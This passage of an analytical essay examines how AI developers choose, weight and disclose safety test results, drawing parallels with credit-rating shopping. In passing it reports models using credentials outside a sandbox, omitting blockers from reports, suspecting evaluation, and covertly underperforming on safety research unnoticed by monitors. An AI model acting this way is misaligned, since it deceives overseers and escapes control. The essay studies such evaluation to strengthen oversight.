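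Developers can still test several variants, withdraw them before testing ends, and receive the results privately, but nobody can stop a test of an already public model once it begins. Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every variant's score and to set a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Private testing has also been common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

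In October 2026 the same operator launched an Alignment Index, which comes closer to scoring safety. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes it as a measure of failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. Money is also at stake. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

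Small gains matter most at the top of a leaderboard. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of match-ups from a leaderboard of this type can change which model comes first.

### Will readers assume the worst?

According to a well-known economic argument, none of this should matter much, because readers will draw conclusions from silence. Suppose every developer has run a certain test, scores are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a developer can either publish its true score or say nothing. If readers assume that silent developers average 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones now average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

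The argument depends on readers knowing that the test took place. Suppose they think only half of developers ran it. Silence might then just mean that there is no result, so readers don't mark a silent developer down as far. The process stops when the lowest published score equals what readers expect of a silent developer. If p is the share of developers with a result, that cutoff is

100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

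Developers that score below 41 stay silent when p is 0.5. The cutoff falls to 24 when p is 0.9, and is still 9 when p is 0.99. Accounting researchers have studied the same problem in company reports. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso show in *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement* that less precise measurements can reduce withholding when outsiders don't know what the firm knows. But in their basic model the imprecision never makes the firm more valuable, so it isn't clear that less precise tests would help.

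AI tests fit the doubtful case better than the ideal one. A missing aiXamine service would be easy to notice because the site lists all nine, but nobody outside Meta could have known that there were 27 variants without an investigation like Singh and colleagues'. Developers' own safety reports often omit tests as well. Readers who knew how many results a developer had chosen from could allow for it. In the nine-component example, a reader who knew the rule could subtract 7.4 points from the best result.

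Publishing must also do the developer little harm. If it hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points in readers' eyes, say because of legal risk or because the details would help attackers, then every developer scoring below 20 in the example above stays silent. Developers scoring just above what readers assume of a silent developer gain too little from publishing to make up for the harm.

Readers also have to understand what they see. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) analysed a market in which only some customers understand a disclosure. When too few do, firms may not disclose voluntarily, and mandatory disclosure can benefit some or all customers. Many buyers of AI products probably lack this understanding and would struggle to tell a good privacy test from a bad one. They won't be suspicious when a developer doesn't report a test they have never heard of.

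### How much choice to allow

Requiring developers to publish everything isn't always practical, and a buyer may read only one number anyway. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) consider someone who can prove some, but not all, of what they know. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, they show that, under certain circumstances, rules limiting that person's choice of what to reveal make disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions.

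For example, a model might take two independent tests, with its developer allowed to publish only one result. If models pass each test 90% of the time, a developer who chooses after seeing both results can publish a pass in 99% of cases, so readers learn almost nothing from a pass. Naming the test in advance would be better, because 10% of developers would then have to publish a fail.

If models pass each test only 10% of the time, readers learn more when the developer chooses which result to disclose after seeing both. A developer that can't show a pass reveals that its model failed both tests, while a fail on a test named in advance leaves the other result unknown. The two rules are equally informative at a pass rate of two thirds, measured by how much the disclosure shifts a reader's estimate of the number of passes.

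That favours fixing the choice in advance when most products pass most tests. It also assumes that readers know exactly how the developer chose. Free choice would mislead less sophisticated readers more often.

Some designers of composite scores deliberately give each rated party the weights that favor it most, a method called benefit-of-the-doubt weighting. For each model, a computer searches for the weights that give that model the highest possible total without giving any model in the comparison more than 100. The resulting weights usually differ from model to model. Each model's weights don't have to add up to 1, because the limit of 100 sets the scale.

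The case for letting developers choose their own weights after seeing the results is strongest when people disagree about the right weights and nobody has the authority to decide. No developer can complain that the weights were stacked against its model. A poor result is also hard to explain away, since the model did badly under the most favourable weights available. When countries are compared, a further argument is that a government's strengths may reflect what its citizens asked for.

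That last argument doesn't carry over well to AI safety. A developer's strengths may reflect what was easy to fix, and a leaked medical record harms a patient just as much if the developer cared more about preventing jailbreaks.

The basic method also gives 100 to any model that comes first on a single component, however badly it does elsewhere. In a comparison of only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o on jailbreaks and privacy, both would score 100. Limits on the weights reduce the problem but don't remove the gain from luck. With the limits in the nine-component example, models of equal quality would each gain 2.5 points on average. This would help all of them reach a fixed pass mark, though it wouldn't favour one over another in a ranking.

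Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, which scores each model under the weights that favor it most, is better at ruling models out than at choosing among them. If a model can't reach an acceptable score even under those weights, a buyer can reject it without first settling which weights are right.

### When developers know the weights in advance

Fixing the weights before the tests removes the gain from choosing them afterwards, but developers then know what counts most and have an incentive to focus their work on it.

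Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of effort among the components, and its result on each one rises with the square root of the effort it spends there, so early improvements come more easily than later ones. The total score is highest when a little more effort would add the same amount on any component, which happens when the effort on each is proportional to the square of its weight. A component with twice the weight of another gets four times the effort, and one with a weight of zero gets none. In the aiXamine user guide's example, hallucination has ten times the weight of code security, so it would get 100 times the effort.

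This is what a buyer should want if the weights match the harm that failures cause and the tests measure real behaviour. Choosing weights after the results would be worse in this respect, because a developer that could put all the weight on its best component would do best to work on only one of the nine.

No set of tests covers everything that matters, and effort spent on tested behaviour may leave less for the rest. The stronger the reward for a high score, the more a developer loses by working on anything the tests leave out. Developers may also raise their scores without improving what the tests were meant to measure.

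Singh and colleagues tested this directly by training three copies of a small Cohere model with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the copies' win rates against one of Meta's models were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes and doesn't represent the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows how easily training on one type of prompt can raise a model's score on similar prompts.

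Operators can use the same incentive deliberately. Arena offers a leaderboard that combines people's votes with checks on whether the models' claims are true. Factuality has a default weight of 25%, and Arena says this makes it practically impossible for an unfactual model to come first. A developer that wants the top place therefore has a reason to improve accuracy as well as win votes.

A component's details can also reward the wrong thing. Until October 2026, one of Arena's measures for AI agents recorded how quickly a model recovered after a failed computer command. A model that never made a mistake got no credit for it. Arena changed the measure to count failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. Under the old measure, a developer could sensibly have trained its model to recover quickly without doing anything to prevent failures.

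## What do AI developers select today, and what do the rules leave to them?

AI developers mostly choose their own safety tests, decide how to run them and pick the outsiders who check the results. The rules now in force require them to describe many of these choices but rarely specify what to choose. The individual results that developers publish give some idea of which components they would select for a composite score.

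### Which results developers publish

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, records which benchmark results developers reported for seven well-known models from 2025. It lists nine benchmarks for capabilities such as mathematics and programming, and another nine for safety and "responsible AI", including BBQ for bias, StrongREJECT for jailbreaks, WMDP for hazardous knowledge and SimpleQA for factual accuracy.

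| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 safety results. Only OpenAI reported StrongREJECT, and at most one of the other eight safety benchmarks had results from two developers. A composite safety score built from these figures would have had almost no basis for comparing the models.

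The table understates how much safety testing developers do. Stanford HAI points out that they also run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming (in which testers attack the system), but rarely disclose the results on a shared set of benchmarks. BBQ dates from 2021 and most of the other safety tests on the list from 2024, so the table leaves out results on newer ones. The capability list is less strict, since a result on MMLU, MMLU-Pro or the multilingual version counts as the same entry. But the lists probably don't explain the whole gap, since Google reported eight capability benchmarks for Gemini 3 and no safety ones.

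Independent leaderboards don't fill much of the gap. According to Stanford HAI, the best-known ones mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics, though Arena has since added its Alignment Index. Part of the gap is reasonable, because a fairness measure suited to a hiring tool may not suit a clinical one. But tests of refusals and jailbreaks apply more widely, and developers still differ a lot in whether and how they report them.

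### How settings affect the published results

Newer models come with safety results from tests outside Stanford's list. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one such test from Anthropic. The test measured how often the model used credentials or files from outside its deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

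Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, which is a more than twelvefold improvement on Mythos 5's 39% but practically no change from Claude Opus 5.5's 3.3%. Both comparisons are public, but a developer that wanted to impress buyers could quote only the first.

The weakened sandbox is itself a configuration choice. It shows how the model behaves with few restrictions, which is useful for judging the model but less useful for judging a product with its safeguards on. A score that mixed results from both setups would be hard to interpret.

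Instructions also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A deployer that builds its own product on the same model without those instructions should probably expect the higher rate of omissions.

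Developers also choose how realistic a test is. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a developer could raise its score by choosing a less realistic test.

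Developers also choose whether to test under attack. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. The number of attempts also affects the score. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a model resists 95% of requests when the evaluator tries once per request. If the evaluator tries ten times and fails the model when any attempt succeeds, it resists 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Both numbers are correct, but readers can't compare them without knowing the number of attempts.

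### The settings that go unreported

That information is usually missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database that combines reported test results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Thirty organisations contributed its 101,955 results, which cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The software matches different names for the same model or test, then flags what each record leaves out.

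Reuel and colleagues first checked whether a reader would have the minimum information needed to rerun a test. For most tests, this meant only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of AI agents, they also looked for details such as the evaluation plan and the limits on what the agent could use. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. Temperature was missing from 93.9%, and none of the agent tests recorded the plan or the limits.

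Developers recorded fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. In the 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

A developer may have disclosed a setting that is missing from the database. If it explains its method on page 90 of a system card (the report that accompanies a new model) and the database takes its score from a leaderboard, the record will look empty. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of what developers have never disclosed. But the required list is short and leaves out the hardware and the random seed, so a record can pass and still be difficult to reproduce.

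The benchmarks also had little documentation. Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 items, including the test's purpose, scoring method and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them. None linked to a plan registered before the test.

Readers can rarely check one reported result against another. Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. But a developer that could choose between two evaluators' results would often stand to gain.

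Only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. This could mean that independent safety testing is healthy. It could also be because developers rarely publish results on public safety benchmarks, as Stanford HAI found, which leaves outsiders to supply most of them. A database of named benchmarks also omits any in-house tests that developers haven't disclosed.

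### Changes to safety frameworks

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In a framework, the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commits to testing for them and states what will happen if a model crosses one. In effect, the developer writes down in advance which tests matter, but this helps only if readers notice when it later changes that choice.

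In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often someone who read only a developer's own account of a framework revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu collected every available public version of the frameworks from twelve developers, seven of which had published at least two versions, and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose or what followed from a result.

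Developers had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. In these accounts, they clearly identified 36% of the changes. They described another 34% only partly, for instance by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without saying which ones. They did not identify the remaining 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

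| Revision | Material changes | Not identified at all | Not identified, or only partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 15% | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 31% | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 24% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 41% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 11% | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 42% | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 62% | 86% |
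| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 25% | 71% |

Zhu calls both groups silent and gives 64% as the main figure. That seems a little harsh on a developer that told readers what kind of commitment had changed. The 30% figure is already bad, and it is easier to defend.

Several of the changes affect who tests a model and what counts as a bad result. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version replaced the number with "historical rates", though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version replaced this commitment with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI left this out of its list of twelve changes.

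Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The same pattern held in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes.

Developers also added 173 new commitments, and additions and strengthenings together slightly outnumbered the losses, so the 75% doesn't mean that the frameworks became weaker overall. But these counts don't show whether the gains mattered more than the losses. For example, a company that adds five promises to hold meetings and removes one firm limit on release may not have made its framework stronger.

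One weakness of the study is how it classified the changes. Zhu used Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks, although their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Zhu made the final decisions on disputed cases, but no other person coded the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed on whether an account had identified a change clearly or only partly. Agreement was much better on whether it had identified the change at all, which is another reason to prefer the 30% figure.

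Anthropic has published redlines, which show every change in wording, for five of its seven revisions, so Zhu did not count those five in the rates above. But Anthropic didn't publish one for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Its account of that revision did not identify some changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

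### Innocent explanations

None of this proves that developers choose results to make themselves look safe. A developer may have dropped a public benchmark because it is saturated, for example, meaning that most good models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. If so, the last published result should be close to the maximum, and an outsider who runs the test on the new model should get a similar result. The developer could also publish the high score anyway. A saturated test adds little to a ranking, but it can still catch a model that has become worse.

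In-house tests may also be more informative than public ones, because the developer can write prompts that were not in the training data and that match how people use its product. Outsiders can look for signs that a developer uses in-house tests for this reason, such as whether it keeps the same test from one model to the next, describes it well enough for others to judge, and publishes bad results as well as good ones.

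Developers sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when the matching tasks were presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Nothing on Stanford's list tests for this behaviour, and a company that published only flattering results would not have disclosed it. An outsider can't tell from one such disclosure how many other bad results the company did not publish.

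The third explanation is that publishing some details can be dangerous. For example, prompts that got a model to give weapon instructions would help people who want to make weapons. That danger is a good reason to withhold the prompts and answers, and sometimes the precise score, but a much weaker reason to withhold the model version, the number of attempts or the fact that a test took place. It hardly explains why developers' records in Evaluation Cards contained no temperature settings or answer limits, since most of those records have nothing to do with weapons.

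Selective reporting should leave a pattern that these explanations don't predict, in which a model does better on the tests its developer published than on those it left out. Suppose an independent evaluator runs ten safety tests and finds that a new model beats its predecessor on five. The developer has published four of the ten results, and all four are improvements. If it had picked the four without regard to the results, the chance of this would be

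C(5,4) / C(10,4) = 5/210 = 2.4%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That would be fairly strong evidence of selection, although a developer might also have improved most on the tests it already reported because those were the ones it worked on. To rule that out, the evaluator would need to know when the developer chose its tests.

Current reporting is too sparse to run this check on one model. Claude Opus 4.5 has the most safety results in Stanford's table, with three of a possible nine. If it had improved on five of the nine, three results picked at random would all be improvements 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. An evaluator would have to pool results from several developers or several generations of models.

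Outsiders can't rerun an in-house test they don't know about, so someone would need to see the developer's full record of which tests it ran and when. A lot depends on whether the rules give anyone that access.

### The EU code and California's law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to keep a safety framework, and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish one. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they initially decide which thresholds to set and which tests to run.

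Under the Code, independent outside evaluators should test a model for the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses these evaluators. SB 53 calls for a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to hire any.

Both sets of rules are meant to stop developers from changing frameworks quietly. According to Zhu's summary of both, signatories to the Code must review their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog recording how and why the framework changed. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within thirty days.

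A developer can meet either duty without listing the individual changes. For example, it might say it made its evaluation commitments more flexible to reflect experience. That gives a reason and a general direction but doesn't tell readers which tests are no longer compulsory. Zhu wants developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This seems a modest request, since the developer presumably knows what it changed.

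There is no sign yet that SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has made developers' accounts of their framework revisions more complete. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before that date, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse, and some of the companies may have changed their frameworks for unrelated reasons.

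### The White House accord

The newest American commitments are voluntary. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company runs controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

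The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no dates either. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. As of 6 December, no date had been set for the auditors to finish their work.

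Somewhat oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The company writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control works as intended even if the company had chosen easy tests. For a composite safety score, this would be like checking that someone had added up the components correctly without asking why privacy had a weight of zero.

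In a Brookings Institution article, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly complains that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of an audit firm that accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers may take as approval of the whole system. The firm may even have helped to design the controls it reviewed.

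Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and wants minimum qualifications for assessors, independent review of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Rules like these would bring business to firms such as Schellman and might keep out smaller research groups that know more about AI models than about formal auditing, so there is reason to be careful with the proposal. The gap is still real, and Wheeler's broader criticism is consistent with this.

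### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would take some of these decisions away from developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December 2026, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What is distinctive about it | What it might change |
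|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Developers could keep much of their say over what counts as safe enough |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | The regulator would have to decide what evidence is good enough |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could see results that the company would not have published |

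The last column shows how each proposal would probably affect the choice of tests. This is an interpretation, and the final texts could differ. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to look for failures as well as advertise successes. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the draft had only one Republican backer.

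A regulator that took over the choice of tests would inherit some hard technical problems. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it also stresses that tests that measure what the assessor wants to know are hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the most important risks. A test written into a regulation might also be out of date before any company had to pass it, because, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

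### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outsiders access under their own agreements. Anthropic (2026) announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

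The comparison with bank examiners is limited because Anthropic chose METR and decided how much access to offer, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Having four assessors makes it less likely that one friendly relationship will shape all the findings, but if OpenAI has to agree to every scope, it can still keep a subject out of all four assessments.

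| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to let the assessors in | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access or scope | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | Agreed separately with each organisation |
| Control over publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

In its first results under the new arrangements, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Although Anthropic had picked METR as an assessor, METR also said publicly that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

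However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions prevent readers from checking most of the best evidence, so they have to take METR's word that it supports METR's conclusion.

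## What happened when borrowers chose their raters and banks set their own risk weights?

Companies and banks that borrow by selling bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them, much as AI developers now choose their own assessors. A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and the best grade is AAA. A high rating makes a bond easier to sell, partly because some pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade and because insurers need less capital for bonds with better ratings.

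Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Now the issuer (the company or bank selling the bond) pays, and investors read the ratings for free. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, date the change to the early 1970s and mention the usual explanation, that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer's investment bank would show a planned security to a rating agency, which ran its model and proposed a rating. The bank could argue for a better one or try another agency. The issuer then decided which ratings to publish. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that the issuer normally paid an agency only if it wanted that agency's rating published.

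This arrangement can fail in two ways. In rating shopping, every agency gives its honest opinion and the issuer publishes the most favorable one. In rating catering, an agency loosens its standards to win the issuer's business. Making issuers publish every rating would address shopping but not catering, because the published ratings would already be too generous.

### Why complexity and competition can make ratings worse

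Skreta and Veldkamp show that published ratings can be too high even when agencies are honest, for the same reason that a developer gains from luck when it reports only its best component. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the rating scale), the highest of three ratings will be 0.85 notches too high on average.

Rating agencies nearly agree on simple bonds, so an issuer gains little by hiding a rating. Publishing them all is more profitable, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Agencies disagree more about complex securities, and past some level of complexity, an issuer profits more by hiding the worse ratings. An issuer might make a security more complex to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

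This would explain why a payment system from the 1970s caused so much trouble only in the 2000s. The complex securities were mostly collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so the top one can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. Skreta and Veldkamp report that sales of one large class of CDOs grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Investors used to simpler bonds had little reason to expect the published ratings to be too high.

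AI safety tests look more like CDOs than simple bonds in this respect. Li and colleagues found no sign of agreement among the four agent benchmarks they compared, so a developer free to publish only one of them could gain a lot by choosing which one.

Investors who know that issuers shop for ratings can allow for it, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, model investors who discount ratings correctly but can't see which agencies an issuer has approached. In their model, prices are right on average, but ratings are still less informative than they could be, and some money goes to the wrong projects.

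Bolton and colleagues add catering, along with "trusting" investors who take ratings at face value. In their model, half of all investments are good, and each agency gets a signal that is right more often than not. If the signal is right 80% of the time, for example, a bad investment gets a good report from one honest agency 20% of the time. With two honest agencies, it gets at least one good report 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time, and the issuer can publish that one and withhold the other. An investor who sees a good report and doesn't know about the other agency will think the investment has an 80% chance of being good, when the true figure is about 73%.

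If both reports were always public, the second agency would clearly help, since two good reports would mean a 94% chance that the investment was good. But Bolton and colleagues find that when borrowers can shop for ratings, investors' money is better allocated with one agency than with two in a wide range of cases.

An agency in their model also inflates a rating when the fee is worth more than the expected damage to its reputation. This is more likely in a boom, when few borrowers default and more investors are trusting, and with a large or regular client. OpenAI's arrangement with its four embedded assessors avoids the simplest kind of ratings shopping because each assessor can publish. But an assessor that hopes for a second contract has a similar reason to be lenient.

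### What the default records show

The best evidence on competition comes from ordinary company bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the market for rating these bonds until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

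Where Fitch gained more market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, and they became less informative about the bonds' market yields and worse at predicting defaults. In one of the analyses, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

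Shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every bond that Fitch did, so issuers could have hidden few ratings. Becker and Milbourn also found that company accounts predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew, so the cause probably wasn't that defaults there were harder to predict. They got similar results when they used only the growth that Fitch's 1995 market shares would have predicted. Fitch didn't expand at random, so some other cause remains possible, but they ruled out the most obvious ones.

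The evidence on complex securities is less clear. If issuers shop for ratings, a security with only one rating is more suspect, because other agencies may have offered a lower one. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on 30,499 securities, mostly mortgage-backed, that 534 CDOs held as collateral. After they accounted for the type of security and when it was issued, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more than one. Among AAA securities, the difference was 13.8 points.

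In the raw figures, though, agencies downgraded securities with more ratings more often, at 12.8% for those with one rating, 16.2% for two and 21.8% for three. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that the more complex securities may have needed more ratings and also been easier to get wrong. That is plausible, but the evidence for ratings shopping then depends on adjusting the raw figures. Single ratings also can't have caused most of the damage, because more than 80% of the securities had two or three.

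One episode does look a lot like ratings shopping. S&P's model for CDOs of company debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made the CDOs look safer. After updating its criteria in December 2005, S&P put parts of 18 deals on watch for a possible rating change. Fourteen of the 18 had a rating only from S&P.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied the CDOs themselves and found the opposite pattern. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Investors had expected otherwise, since they accepted slightly lower interest on deals that both agencies had rated.

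| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they followed | Securities that CDOs held as collateral | 2,790 CDOs |
| End of the data | January 2008 | June 2010 |
| Share with a single rating | 6% | 11% (only one of Moody's and S&P) |
| Result for a single rating | 6.1 points more likely to be downgraded | Odds of default 0.28 times those with both |

The two studies followed different securities for different lengths of time, and the earlier one stopped before many of the worst downgrades. Both findings could be correct for the securities they covered, although single-rated deals still did better when Griffin and colleagues looked only at CDOs made from the kind of collateral in the earlier study. Their evidence is limited because only about one deal in nine had a single rating, and those deals may have differed in ways the controls missed.

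Their more convincing evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which they could see both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57%. Yet in the full sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by value.

The agencies narrowed the gap with adjustments outside their models. If Moody's model allowed 10% more of a deal to be AAA than S&P's did, S&P typically raised its own figure by 7%. When S&P's model was more lenient by the same amount, Moody's typically raised its figure by 3.5%. Larger adjustments predicted larger downgrades, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the adjustments had reflected information that the models lacked.

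Catering better explains why one agency's adjustments followed its rival's assumptions. An honest mistake in both models wouldn't explain that, although it could also have produced thousands of bad AAA ratings and probably produced some of them. Griffin and colleagues point out, though, that agencies only need to cater because issuers can shop. They quote Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, who told the official inquiry into the crisis about turning down one questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

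A buyer of AI products may therefore learn little more from two favourable assessments than from one if both evaluators need the developer's business and each knows what the other will accept.

### What became of the reforms

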